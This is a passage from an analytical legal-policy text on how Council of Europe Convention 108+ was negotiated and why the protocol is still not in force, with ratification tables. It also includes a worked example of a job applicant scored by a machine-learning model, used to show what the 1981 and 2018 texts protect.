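The Commission negotiated for the EU while the EU's own legislators were still arguing over the GDPR. In February 2014 it recorded "initial support" for most of the opening clauses. By December it had placed a general reservation on the whole text and, according to the Council of Europe, specific reservations on consent, sensitive data and impact assessments, to keep those provisions consistent with the EU reform. It had good reason to wait, because conflicting rules would have forced member states to break one set. At CAHDATA's last meeting, seven weeks after the EU adopted the GDPR, delegates lifted reservations on four provisions.

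The GDPR therefore explains most of the 18 months between the December 2014 and June 2016 meetings, but not the 23 months that followed, when the EU's text was final. Even without the GDPR, the ministers might not have adopted the protocol in 2015, since Russia already had reservations about transfers and voting.

Wording also moved from the GDPR into the protocol. The table compares CAHDATA's two texts with the GDPR.

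| Subject | December 2014 | June 2016 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing data | History, statistics and science | Public-interest archives, scientific or historical research, statistics | Same as June 2016 |
| Sensitive data | Racial origin | Racial or ethnic origin | Same as June 2016 |
| Solely automated decisions | No specific exception | Allowed if a law authorises them and provides safeguards | Same exception, among others |
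| Test for exceptions | Necessary and proportionate | Must also respect the essence of fundamental rights | Same as June 2016 |
| Grounds for exceptions | National security, public safety, crime and others | Adds defence, criminal penalties and the general public interest | Includes all three additions |

Some of these phrases are older than the GDPR. For example, the EU's 1995 directive already referred to ethnic origin and defence. But it is hard to explain so many matching changes at a single meeting, so soon after the GDPR's adoption, unless delegates were working from the EU text.

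The evidence that the GDPR shaped the ideas behind the revision is weaker. The experts' November 2012 draft already required controllers to examine the likely impact of their processing in advance. The draft came ten months after the Commission proposed the GDPR, but the consultation came before the proposal, and both texts drew on the same directive. The experts also wanted products and services designed with data protection in mind. Germany supported this, but Ireland called such a duty on manufacturers unworkable. CAHDATA instead required controllers and processors, the firms that handle data on a controller's behalf, to take technical and organisational measures.

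The GDPR offered no model for the clauses on security agencies, outside evaluation and voting. It does not cover national security, which EU treaties leave to member states, and as EU law it relies on the EU's own courts and institutions.

### National security and defence

Under the 1981 text, states could shield security files through the exceptions in Article 9 or, as Ireland did, exclude them from the Convention by declaration. The experts' draft deleted the right to make such declarations, and the EU supported the deletion. Every security agency would then fall under the Convention, so the scope of the exceptions would matter more.

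In April 2014 the Czech Republic asked for national security exceptions to the rules on regulators and on the information they receive about transfers abroad. The Netherlands wanted states to be able to depart from most of the basic principles, including the protection of sensitive data, under an "accessible and foreseeable law". Belgium and Hungary argued instead that some principles, such as lawful processing, should allow no exceptions. The EU's common position supported the draft, which contained none of the Czech or Dutch additions.

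The December 2014 text still had no special clause for security, but the June 2016 meeting added one. It let states exempt processing for national security and defence from the regulator's oversight of transfers and from its powers to investigate, issue decisions, approve transfer safeguards and go to court. The exemption had to be set out in law and be necessary and proportionate, and the processing still had to be subject to "independent and effective review and supervision".

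This gave the Czechs almost exactly what they had asked for. The Dutch got less, because the exceptions did not cover the rules on sensitive data. Russia took a "special position" on the general exceptions, but the meeting report does not explain what Russia wanted. When Russia ratified the 1981 text, it claimed the right to limit people's access to their own data for reasons of state security and public order.

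The exception widened again before adoption. The final Article 11 also lets states exempt security and defence processing from outside evaluation under Article 4(3). The required review is now conducted "under the domestic legislation of the respective Party". Another late change made the duty to demonstrate compliance subject to national laws adopted under the security clause. These changes favoured governments that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny of their security services, but the public papers do not identify who proposed them.

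Convention 108+ covers security agencies that states could previously exclude altogether, but it lets a state limit oversight of them by its ordinary regulator and foreign evaluators. States have interpreted the exceptions broadly. France declared that its security and defence bodies need not report data breaches to the regulator, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. In June 2021 the researcher Charlotte Dietrich presented the Council of Europe's data protection committee with a report on the need for guidance on Article 11.

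### Outside evaluation

The 1981 text has no system for checking whether parties comply. The experts' 2012 draft would have let a new body, the Convention Committee, evaluate whether each party was keeping its commitments, and would have required parties to submit reports. The committee would also have reviewed parties periodically and decided what they should do if they fell short.

CAHDATA kept the principle of evaluation but weakened the committee's powers. Under the December 2014 text, the committee could evaluate "the effectiveness of the measures" a party had taken in its law, and the party only had to "contribute actively". The text dropped the reporting duty and the word "periodically", and the committee could recommend measures but no longer decide on them. The experts had also wanted the committee to be able to assess a non-party on its own initiative, but the text allowed this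 only at the request of the state or organisation concerned.

The EU supported the move from decisions to recommendations in April 2014, and the December text contains no reservation on evaluation from Russia or the Commission. This part of the revision seems to have caused less open conflict than voting or transfers, perhaps because CAHDATA had already removed what governments would have resisted.

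### Transfers and jurisdiction

The Convention's provision for free data flows between parties conflicted with the EU's conditions on transfers, so EU members risked breaching one set of rules by following the other. This risk grew as more non-European states joined.

The experts proposed an exemption for parties bound by common rules within a regional organisation. It did not cover transfers governed by contracts or similar safeguards. In April 2014 the Commission asked to remove that limit because EU members might need to restrict those transfers too. Spain questioned the need for the change, and Slovenia wanted a clearer definition of a regional organisation. The limit was removed by December. Russia entered a reservation and still objected in June 2016.

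The final Article 14(1) keeps the EU's exemption and adds one that any party can use. A state may block a transfer if there is a "real and serious risk" that the transfer, or an onward transfer to a non-party, would lead to circumvention of the Convention. The new exemption extends the 1981 rule on data passing through one party to a country outside the treaty. It looks like a concession to Russia and others, since it gives them their own ground for restricting transfers, but no public document describes it that way.

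Governments also disagreed about which processing each state had to regulate. The Czech Republic wanted the Convention to refer to a state's "territory", while Spain thought the broader term "jurisdiction" essential. The word "jurisdiction" stayed in Article 3, despite a Russian "special position" on that paragraph. The 2016 draft explanatory report said that a foreign company could fall within a state's jurisdiction by offering people there goods or monitoring their behaviour, much as under the GDPR. The final report omits the passage.

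The omission matters more than it would have in 1981, because the final report, which the ministers endorsed, describes itself as part of the context for interpreting the treaty's terms. The original commentary and the 2016 draft both disclaimed any authority to interpret the treaty. The change gave governments more reason to argue over the report's wording. In August 2016 Russia declined to discuss the passages on the disputed articles.

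### How the EU would vote

The revision lets the EU join the Convention alongside its member states. The experts proposed that in areas of EU competence the EU should have one vote for each of its member states in the treaty. In June 2016 that meant 28 of 48 votes.

Russia objected to the paragraph from at least December 2014, when the Commission also had a reservation on it. In a statement attached to the June 2016 report, Russia called the arrangement "clearly unbalanced and prejudicial" to parties outside the EU. It said the EU would automatically have the majority needed for most decisions while the committee was gaining powers. It promised to pursue the matter.

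Russia had a strong point and some leverage. The ministers could adopt a protocol over its objection, but under the 1981 text an amendment took effect only after every party had accepted it. If the ministers outvoted Russia, it might then refuse to ratify the protocol, so they had a reason to keep negotiating.

The European Commission's 2018 memorandum describes the settlement as an answer to "concerns regarding the weight of the Union vote" and does not name Russia. The EU kept its block vote, but the committee's substantive decisions need a four-fifths majority. A finding that a party is not complying needs both that majority and a majority of the parties outside the EU. The party under review cannot vote, and the EU and its members do not vote on reviews of matters within EU competence. Changing these voting rules requires unanimity.

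If all 55 current parties voted, a four-fifths majority would be 44 votes. The EU's 27 members would need 17 others to pass a decision, but any 12 states could block one. The compromise therefore prevents the EU from dominating the committee but also makes it hard for the committee to act. Non-European parties such as Uruguay gained the same protection without publicly asking for it.

### The entry-into-force rule

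Under the December 2014 draft, the protocol would enter into force either when all parties had ratified it or two years after it opened for signature, if no existing party had objected. An objection would delay entry into force until the objecting state ratified. The two-year figure was still in square brackets, meaning delegates had not settled it.

If the ministers had kept that rule and nobody had objected, the protocol would have taken effect in late 2020. But one objection could have blocked it indefinitely. The rule would also have bound states whose parliaments had not approved the new duties, which may be why governments abandoned it. The reason and date of the change are not in the papers. Acceptance by silence remains possible only for future amendments, where the ministers must agree unanimously to use it and the waiting period is three years.

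Article 37 of the final protocol kept ratification by all parties as the main route and replaced the silent route with a threshold. From October 2023 the protocol could enter into force among the states that had ratified it if there were at least 38 of them, about three quarters of the 51 parties in mid-2018. The EU's 28 members needed at least ten other states to reach that number.

The threshold meant that no single state could block the protocol, but it required far more governments to act than the five that had brought the 1981 text into force. Parties can also apply the protocol provisionally before it enters into force, but only with other parties that have declared they will do the same. At Elsinore the ministers urged every party to begin its national approval process within a year of the opening for signature, so that the protocol could enter into force within three years, by October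 2021.

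## Why the 2018 revision is still not in force

When the ministers' target date of October 2021 passed, 14 states had ratified the 2018 protocol. By late November 2026, 34 had ratified it, but it needs 38 to enter into force. Until four more states ratify, the 1981 text governs relations among all 55 parties to Convention 108, including the 34 that have ratified the protocol.

### Article 37

Under Article 37, the protocol can take effect once every party to the Convention has consented. Since 10 October 2023, five years after it opened for signature, it can also take effect among just the states that have consented, if there are at least 38 of them. The Council of Europe text specifies a three-month wait for the first route but not for the second.

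The protocol can no longer enter into force by unanimous ratification, because that would require Russia to ratify it. Russia remains a party to the Convention, but the Council of Europe expelled it on 16 March 2022 and has treated its signature of the protocol as suspended since that day.

Governments had a reason to set the figure high, because the Convention's members would split into two groups with different duties if only a few moved to the new text. At Elsinore the ministers said they wanted an "all-encompassing legal regime", according to the Council of Europe's record of the decision, and told their deputies to review progress regularly, starting a year after the text opened for signature. Even so, 38 ratifications would leave as many as 17 states on the 1981 text. The terms of entry into force were among the last points to be settled. In its advice on the draft, a committee of the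 Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) noted that governments still disagreed about them after more than six years.

If the protocol takes effect by the 38-party route, the drafters also required at least 34 parties to be present whenever the new Convention Committee meets. With exactly 38 parties, five absences would prevent a meeting. The usual two-thirds quorum would be 26 parties.

The 1981 convention needed five ratifications by Council of Europe members to enter into force. Under that rule, the protocol would have entered into force on 1 October 2020, after Poland deposited its ratification on 10 June. The Council returned to a threshold of five for the AI Convention.

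### Ratifications by year

The dates below come from the Dutch government's database entry for the Council of Europe protocol.

| Year | States that ratified | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bulgaria, Croatia | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | Lithuania, Serbia, Poland, Mauritius, Estonia, Cyprus, Malta, Finland | 8 | 10 |
| 2021 | Spain, Italy, Uruguay, Germany, North Macedonia | 5 | 15 |
| 2022 | Armenia, Romania, Austria, Albania, Andorra | 5 | 20 |
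| 2023 | Iceland, France, Argentina, Liechtenstein, Slovakia, Slovenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Switzerland, Portugal, Hungary, San Marino | 11 | 31 |
| 2024 | None | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | Greece, Monaco | 2 | 33 |
| 2026, to late November | Moldova | 1 | 34 |

Moldova became the 34th state to ratify the 2018 protocol on 15 May 2026, when it deposited its ratification at a ministers' session in its capital (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). As of 24 November, the Dutch log of changes to the protocol showed nothing later. The Council of Europe's monthly list of treaty actions, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), also had no entry for the protocol in the first days of November.

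The original Convention had ten parties after almost ten years, so the protocol's 34 ratifications in eight years are fast by comparison. The states that have ratified took a median of about two years and seven months from signature, close to the figure for the 1981 text. This understates the delay because it leaves out states that have signed but not ratified. The median for all 46 signatories is more than three and a half years.

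In 2023, the busiest year, eight states ratified before the 38-party route opened in October, and three more ratified in the following six weeks. The approaching date may have encouraged them, since the revision could then take effect for the first time without every party ratifying. If so, the encouragement did not last, as no state ratified for more than 15 months after the 31st ratification. Three have ratified in the past three years, and at that pace the 38th ratification would come around 2030.

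### The amendments of 1999

An earlier change to the Convention failed for lack of ratifications. On 15 June 1999 the Committee of Ministers approved amendments that would have let the European Communities, the EU's forerunners, become a party. *Amendments to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, lists 33 acceptances, from Belgium's on 1 July 1999 to Russia's on 15 May 2013. The amendments never took effect because every party had to accept them.

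New states kept joining the Convention, and each one became another state whose acceptance the amendments needed.

| End of year | Parties to Convention 108 | Acceptances of the 1999 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 21 | 14 |
| 2005 | 35 | 25 |
| 2010 | 43 | 31 |
| 2015 | 47 | 33 |
| 2019 | 55 | 33 |

The 1999 amendments were seven acceptances short of entering into force at the end of 2000 and 22 short at the end of 2019. In 2024, members of the Dutch lower house were surprised to learn that the amendments were still pending, and asked the government which states had not accepted them and what the prospects were (Tweede Kamer, 2024). Under Article 37 of the 2018 protocol, the amendments will lose their purpose if the protocol enters into force.

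The 2001 additional protocol, which requires independent data protection regulators, is a separate treaty that binds only the states that join it. It took effect in 2004 and now has 44 parties. The 2018 protocol's option to take effect with 38 parties is a compromise between that method and requiring every party to ratify.

A settled objection to changing the Convention probably does not explain the delay among EU states, because no EU member has held back from both the 1999 amendments and the 2018 protocol. Spain, Bulgaria, Malta, Romania and Slovenia never accepted the amendments, even though these imposed no new data protection duties and were in the interest of the EU's own members. All five have since ratified the much more demanding protocol. The eight EU states that have not ratified the protocol all accepted the amendments.

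### The 21 states that have not ratified

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed on 10 October 2018 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Russia (signature suspended), Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Signed later | Tunisia (2019), Cabo Verde (2023) |
| Never signed | Azerbaijan, Denmark, Georgia, Mexico, Montenegro, Morocco, Senegal, Türkiye, Ukraine |

States that signed early have been less likely to ratify. Of the 21 that signed at the opening ceremony, 11 have ratified, compared with 23 of the 25 that signed later. One likely reason is that signing at a ceremony takes a government little effort, while a state that signs in its own time often has its approval procedure under way. Malta ratified four months after signing, and Mauritius did both on the same day.

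Five of the eight non-European parties are in the table. Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay have ratified.

### Stricter duties

Convention 108+ requires more of states than the 1981 text did. Firms must report serious data breaches, regulators must be independent and able to impose sanctions, and the state must submit to outside evaluation. A state must have the necessary laws in force by the time it ratifies, and Article 39 allows no reservations.

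These duties are not new for many holdouts. Eight are EU members: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. They have applied the GDPR since 2018, as has Norway through the European Economic Area. The United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Any four of these ten could bring the protocol into force, so the strictness of the duties cannot be the main reason it has stalled.

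The revision's strictness probably does matter elsewhere. Of the 30 states that apply the GDPR, 21 (70 per cent) have ratified it, compared with 13 (52 per cent) of the other 25. That gap could have other causes, such as closer political ties to Strasbourg. The Kingdom of the Netherlands offers a cleaner comparison, because a single government has to apply the same treaty to territories with very different laws.

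The state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen, told the Dutch Senate in *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026) that the European part of the Netherlands did not have to change any law for the revision. The Caribbean part, where EU data protection law does not apply, has a great deal to do. Aruba's statute follows a Dutch law that the Netherlands replaced in 2001, and those of Curaçao and Sint Maarten follow its successor, which the GDPR replaced. Bonaire, Saba and Sint Eustatius have their own act and the only fully working regulator, but by 2019 it had concentrated on information and training and had not begun enforcement. Firms on those three islands still have no legal duty to report data breaches.

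Since 2021 the four countries of the Kingdom of the Netherlands have been writing a shared data protection law with a joint regulator. The government expected a full draft in the second half of 2026, consultation in 2027 and a bill before the four parliaments in 2028. If all went well, the law might be enacted during 2030, though van Bruggen warned that the timetable was very uncertain. The protocol requires no legislation in the Netherlands itself, but it requires about nine years' work in Curaçao and Aruba. Senegal or Tunisia may face something similar, without a European government paying for part of the help.

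In 2025 Mexico abolished its independent data protection institute and gave its work to a government ministry, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Article 15 of Convention 108+ requires.

### Overlap with the GDPR

Because of the GDPR, an EU state can ratify the protocol easily but gains little by doing so. Van Bruggen wrote that accepting the protocol would not raise the level of data protection in the European Netherlands. The benefit she claimed was that the country would no longer have conflicting obligations under EU and Council of Europe law. Her predecessor, Franc Weerwind, had called ratification urgent for the same reason in a letter to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2023).

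That benefit arrives only when the protocol enters into force. Until then, states that have ratified get none of it, so a government loses little by letting others ratify first.

EU institutions delayed their members' ratification only briefly. Parts of the protocol cover matters that the EU regulates, but the EU could not join because only parties to the Convention could sign. The Council of the European Union (2019) therefore authorised member states to ratify in the EU's interest. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the European Parliament approved the authorisation by 624 votes to 12, and it took effect on 9 April 2019. Members then had two and a half years until the ministers' target date.

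Overlap gives governments little incentive to ratify, but it does not explain which of them did. Lithuania and Estonia ratified in 2020, but Latvia has not. Finland also ratified that year, while Sweden has only signed and Denmark has not signed. Iceland and Liechtenstein have ratified, but Norway has not. These neighbours have nearly identical data protection law, so the difference must come partly from what happened inside each government.

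### National security

An EU member's most plausible legal objection to the protocol is that it goes beyond EU law on national security and defence. Article 38 cancels every declaration by which a party excluded categories of files from the Convention, including Ireland's for state security files. Ireland has not ratified the protocol, and neither have the Czech Republic and the Netherlands, which sought wider security exceptions in the negotiations.

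Disagreement over the security and defence exceptions does not explain the pattern of ratification well. The Czech Republic largely got what it wanted, and the Dutch government now maintains that its laws on defence and intelligence data already comply, yet neither country has ratified. Nor has Belgium, which wanted narrower exceptions. France had the most explicit difficulty, the breach-reporting exemption for its security and defence bodies, but it ratified in 2023.

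British law also counts against the security explanation. Parliament wrote a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 for the intelligence services and modelled it on the revised Convention, so the agencies most likely to object have worked under similar rules for years. Spain has stated that a British ratification covering Gibraltar would not change its view of the territory's status, but that does not stop Britain from ratifying. With no obvious legal obstacle left, low priority is the most likely reason for the British delay, though this is inferred from the state of the law, not from anything ministers have said.

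Security concerns may still be decisive for some governments. Governments rarely publish the advice of their intelligence services, so such objections would seldom appear in parliamentary papers.

### Time in parliament and time before it

The Dutch papers show that about five years of the delay came before the approval bill reached parliament. The Netherlands signed on 10 October 2018, and its government sent the bill to the lower house on 23 October 2023, 13 days after the 38-party route had opened and a month before a general election. Weerwind admitted that preparation had taken longer than expected, blamed circumstances he did not specify, and asked members to give the bill priority.

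The Dutch House of Representatives passed the bill to approve the revision on 30 September 2025, with only the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, voting against (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Senators in the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, then asked two rounds of written questions, and the government answered the second on 4 September 2026.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Preparation by the government | 5 years |
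| Lower house | 23 months |
| Senate, up to the second set of answers | 11 months |

Most of the eight years passed before parliament had anything to vote on. A crowded parliamentary schedule is a fair explanation for part of the delay. Twenty-three months is a long time for a bill that almost nobody opposed, but an election and a change of government took up some of that time.

The Senate's questions also delayed ratification. Many in the first round concerned cost, staffing, supervision and the priorities of local administrations on the Caribbean islands. The second round, in Eerste Kamer's *Tweede verslag van de vaste commissie voor Digitalisering* (2026), came only from the PVV, whose senators asked, among other things, whether the islands would need new digital infrastructure to meet the protocol's security requirements. The government replied in Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding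 van het tweede verslag* (2026) that they would not, and that ratification for the European part could follow soon after the Senate agreed. Senators had every right to ask, since the bill approves the protocol for the whole Kingdom, but their questions about territories where the protocol will not apply before 2030 held up ratification for the European part, which required no new law.

Crowded parliaments do not explain the overall pattern well. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted legislatures everywhere, eight states ratified. In 2024 none did.

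The explanation that governments gave ratification low priority fits the most evidence: the five years of preparation in The Hague, the near-random split between neighbours, the change of holdouts between 1999 and 2018, and the absence of organised opposition. It also fits the fact that some states ratified to mark an occasion, as Moldova did while hosting the ministers and Spain did on 28 January 2021, exactly 40 years after the Convention opened. But almost any unexplained delay can be attributed to low priority, and only the Dutch record is detailed enough to test the explanation closely. It is the best available explanation for the EU holdouts, though stricter duties probably matter more for states without GDPR-style law.

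The Netherlands could be the 35th state if the Senate approves the bill. That would still leave three to find.

### Joining both texts at once

The delay has also made joining the Convention more complicated. Under Article 36(2) of the protocol, a state that was not a party when the protocol opened for signature can join the Convention only if it accedes to the protocol at the same time.

As worded, the rule in Article 36(2) covered Argentina and Morocco, which both joined the Convention in 2019, but neither acceded to the protocol. Argentina signed it in September 2019, as an existing party would, and ratified it in April 2023. Morocco has not signed. The ministers had invited both states before the protocol opened for signature, according to *Opening for signature of the Protocol amending the Convention 108* (2018), a notice from UODO, the Polish data protection authority. Officials may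 have thought it unfair to change the terms of an invitation already given, but this is a guess, and the article makes no exception for such cases.

No state has yet joined under the rule, though Costa Rica, the candidate closest to joining, could be the first. A newcomer must bring its law up to the standard of Convention 108+ before it joins, but it then joins only the 1981 treaty, which provides no evaluation of other parties, and it cannot be certain when the rest will follow. This may be one reason why accessions stopped in 2019, though several candidates had dropped out for other reasons.

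A newcomer could, however, help bring the protocol into force. Article 37 requires 38 parties but does not specify how they must join, so an accession would appear to count towards the total.

### Provisional application

Five states have declared provisional application: Bulgaria and Norway when they signed in 2018, and Lithuania, Estonia and Cyprus when they ratified in 2020. Bulgaria's and Norway's declarations took effect on 1 February 2019, so Norway has applied the protocol provisionally for almost eight years without ratifying it.

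The declarations of early application have little practical effect, because they apply only between the states that make them, and these five already apply the GDPR to one another. Early application could add protection mainly in national security and defence, which the GDPR does not cover. No state outside the European Economic Area has made a declaration, although early application would change most for those states. Fifteen of the 34 ratifiers are outside the EU, and if Switzerland, Argentina and Uruguay had made declarations, the protocol would by now have some practical effect beyond that of the EU's own rules.

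Provisional application cannot provide the outside evaluation that was one of the revision's main gains. Van Bruggen told the Senate that the Convention's present committee has approved an expert report and a questionnaire on how evaluations might work. But only the new Convention Committee can adopt the procedure, and it will first meet within a year after the protocol enters into force.

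## How a 1981 text was applied to new technology

Because the 2018 protocol is not in force, states have had to apply wording from 1981 to search engines, smartphones and machine learning. The drafters had tried to prepare for this with technology-neutral wording, which names activities and principles rather than particular machines or techniques. The Council of Europe's *Modernisation of Convention 108* calls that approach "an undeniable strength". De Terwangne (2021), in *La Convention 108 du Conseil de l'Europe pour la protection des données*, wrote that the legal answers of 1981, when there was no internet, social network or artificial intelligence to deal with, had proved insufficient. Neither source is neutral, so the texts themselves are better evidence. The Council is describing its own treaty, and de Terwangne, a Belgian law professor, co-wrote the expert report on the treaty's gaps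 that preceded the revision.

### Wording that lasted and wording that did not

| Subject | 1981 text | 2018 text |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information about an identified or identifiable person | Same |
| Purpose | Data stored for specified and legitimate purposes | Data collected for explicit, specified and legitimate purposes |
| Amount of data | Adequate, relevant and not excessive | Same |
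| Time limit | Identifiable no longer than the purpose requires | Same |
| Security | Appropriate measures for data in automated files | Appropriate measures by controllers and processors |
| What the rules cover | Automated data files and automatic processing | Data processing |
| Who is responsible | The controller of the file | Whoever has decision-making power, alone or jointly |

The definition of personal data is the clearest success, since the 2018 protocol left it unchanged. Its official interpretation, however, changed a great deal. The Council of Europe's 1981 commentary defined "identifiable" as easily identified and excluded identification by "very sophisticated methods". A phone's serial number might therefore not have counted as personal data if only an expert could trace it to the owner. The Council's 2018 commentary excludes only identification that would take unreasonable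 time, effort or resources, a standard that will change with technology. It also covers singling a person out without knowing their name, for instance through an IP address, location data or the combination of devices they use.

The definition of personal data lasted partly because it was general enough for later readers to interpret differently. Dinant, de Terwangne and Moiny (2010), in their expert report on the treaty's gaps, *Rapport sur les lacunes de la Convention n° 108*, doubted that this would be enough. Dinant, a computer scientist, argued that "personal data" had become both too vague and too narrow. He distinguished information that describes a person, such as being Corsican, from information that makes it possible to follow one, such as an IP address. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the small radio tags that shops use against theft all give out a fixed serial number to any device that requests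 it, even when the owner is not using them. Location adds meaning, because the place may be a mosque, a psychiatric hospital or a trade union office. The 2018 commentary met much of this criticism without changing the definition.

The rules on purpose and security also held up well. Both commentaries tie the security duty to the current state of the art rather than to a list of measures, so the duty grows as technology advances. The rule on purpose needed a small change. The 1981 definition of processing excluded the collection of data, except under the rule on fair and lawful obtaining and the rules on transfers. The 2018 text covers data from the point of collection, which matters more when a website gathers data about every visit than when a clerk fills in a form.

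The term "automated data file" aged badly. The Council of Europe's resolutions of 1973 and 1974 referred to "electronic data banks", but by 1980 that phrase had acquired a narrower technical meaning. The drafters replaced it with a term covering any set of data undergoing automatic processing, including data in several places that computers bring together. The definition was broad enough for almost anything, but the right of access that the Council attached to it is useful only to people who know whom to ask. Dinant and colleagues cited a 2009 Berkeley study that found Google Analytics, a tool for measuring web traffic, on 88 per cent of a sample of 400,000 websites. Few visitors to those sites would have thought to ask Google for its file on them.

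"Controller of the file" has a similar weakness. The 1981 text defines the controller as the body that national law puts in charge of a file, and the commentary limits this to the person ultimately responsible. That fits an employer with a payroll, but on a social network the users choose what to post, the company decides which privacy settings they can have, and other firms' applications read the profiles. The Council of Europe's 2018 text defines the controller by who has decision-making power in fact, allows for several controllers at once, and gives firms that process data on a controller's behalf their own duties. It also drops the word "file" from both definitions.

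### Regulators and transfer rules in 2001

A flexible definition can be interpreted to cover new devices, but it cannot create a data protection regulator, which the 1981 text did not require. The text also contained little about transfers to countries outside the treaty.

The additional protocol of 8 November 2001 filled two gaps in the Convention, on supervisory authorities and on transfers to countries outside it. The Dutch government's treaty series, *Tractatenblad*, printed the English text as *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2003). Article 1 requires each state to have at least one authority with powers to investigate, intervene, and go to court or alert the courts. The authority must hear complaints and act "in complete independence", and its decisions can be appealed in court. Article 2 allows transfers to a country or organisation outside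 the Convention only if it ensures an adequate level of protection. States may make exceptions for important public interests, for the interests of the person concerned, or where safeguards such as a contract satisfy the regulator.

The protocol brought the treaty into line with existing practice and was not a response to a new technology. Several European states had had regulators since the 1970s, and the EU's 1995 directive already contained both of the protocol's rules in similar language. Technology mattered only because more data was crossing borders.

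The protocol also gives an early sign of how much a phrase's effect depends on who interprets it. When Germany signed on 8 November 2001, it declared that its regulators were completely independent even where they were part of a hierarchical administration. Nobody had the power under Convention 108 to rule on that declaration. The EU directive also used the phrase "complete independence", and in March 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had breached the directive by letting state governments supervise the authorities responsible for the private sector.

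### What the 2018 text had to add

Article 6 of the 1981 text lists sensitive data, and a list goes out of date in a way that a principle does not. The 2018 protocol adds genetic data, biometric data that uniquely identify a person, ethnic origin and trade union membership. Biometric data are measurements of the body or its features, such as a fingerprint or a face template. According to the 2018 commentary, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that permit identification, so ordinary security footage from a shopping area generally does not qualify. The drafters of 1981 had considered including trade union membership but left it to each country, because it was sensitive in some places and not in others.

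The remaining additions are duties and rights. Controllers must tell people, without being asked, what they are doing with their data. They must notify the regulator of breaches that may seriously interfere with people's rights. The text does not require them to tell the people affected, though the commentary says a regulator should be able to order it. Before they begin processing data, they must examine the likely impact and design the processing to reduce the risk, which the commentary says they can do "without excessive formalities".

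The 2018 text gives individuals a new right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are considered. They may also ask for the reasoning behind processing whose results are applied to them, and may object to the processing. Dinant and colleagues had devoted sections to nearly all of these points in 2010. They also had sections on a right not to be tracked and a right to anonymity, which the 2018 text does not include.

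Lawmakers had considered automated decisions before 1981. A French law of January 1978 let people know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them, in words close to those of the 2018 protocol. Louis Joinet, a French magistrate who had worked on that law, was for a time chairman of the committee of experts that drafted Convention 108. But the drafters were looking for principles common to all the national laws, and this right was not common enough. The Convention's coverage therefore reflected the limits of agreement in 1981 as well as its technology-neutral wording, and flexible interpretation could not later add a right that the governments had not agreed to.

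### A job applicant and a score

To see what difference the additions make, suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for a job. It has bought a machine-learning model from a software firm, which trained it on the records of the retailer's past employees. The model scores each applicant out of 100, and the system sends a rejection to everyone below 60, including one applicant who scores 54.

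The 1981 text applies without difficulty to a retailer that uses a machine learning model to screen job applications. An application is personal data, and the model performs logical and arithmetical operations on it, which is how the Convention describes automatic processing. The retailer therefore cannot avoid the Convention by arguing that its drafters had not heard of machine learning. Under Article 5, if the model uses an applicant's postcode or typing speed, she can argue that the data are not relevant to the job. If it misread her employment dates, the data are inaccurate. Former employees may also have a complaint, because the retailer stored their records to manage and pay them and then used those records to train the model, but this would not help the applicant.

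Article 8 gives her a right of access, but it is less useful than it looks. She can ask whether the retailer has a file on her and receive an intelligible copy. If the retailer kept the score, she will learn that it was 54. If the system deleted the score after sending the email, the retailer may have nothing to disclose, because the article refers to data "stored in the automated data file". In either case, she has to suspect that software was involved before she thinks of asking.

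Under the 1981 text, an applicant whom a retailer's model scores at 54 has no right to know why, or to put her side of the case before a rejection becomes final. The retailer has no duty to check in advance whether the model treats some groups of applicants worse than others. Individuals cannot sue on the Convention, so her protection depends in any case on her national law. Article 11 lets states give more protection than the Convention does, and many do.

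Under the 2018 text, the retailer's duties begin before she applies. It needs a legal basis to process her data, and her consent would be a weak one, because the commentary says consent is not free if refusing would disadvantage the person. The retailer must examine the model's likely impact on applicants and design the process to reduce the risks. If the software firm processes the applications on the retailer's behalf, the firm must do the same where applicable. The retailer must then tell applicants the purpose and legal basis of the processing, the categories of data it uses, who receives the data, and anything else they need for the processing to be fair, which the commentary says can include the reasoning behind it.

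After the rejection, she can ask for that reasoning. The 2018 commentary gives the example of credit scoring, where a person should learn the logic behind a "yes" or "no", not only the result. She can also argue that the decision significantly affected her and that nobody considered her views. The commentary says she should be able to point out inaccurate data or show that the profile does not fit her situation. If the retailer refuses, she can take the matter to an independent regulator.

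These rights still have limits, and some of them matter a great deal for machine learning.

- **A person in the loop.** The right to have her views considered applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a manager glances at the list of scores and clicks "reject", the retailer can say that a human decided. Her right to the reasoning survives, because that clause does not contain the word "solely".
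- **A law that permits it.** The same right disappears if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **What counts as reasoning.** A model may combine hundreds of variables in ways its makers cannot easily describe. Neither the text nor the commentary settles whether she should get a list of the main factors, an account of what would have changed the result, or something else.
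- **Indirect discrimination.** The 1981 text protects data "revealing" racial origin. The 2018 text protects such data when someone processes them "for the information they reveal". If her postcode happens to correlate with ethnic origin but the retailer was not trying to find out her origin, the older wording arguably protects her better.

Neither text gives her a right to a different outcome. The retailer may listen to her, reconsider and reject her again.

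An applicant in the EU is better protected, because the GDPR has rules on automated decisions and a court to interpret them. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a contract. This largely addresses the problem of a manager who clicks "reject" on the basis of a score. Convention 108+ has similar wording but will have no court of its own to interpret it.

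### Recommendations and guidelines

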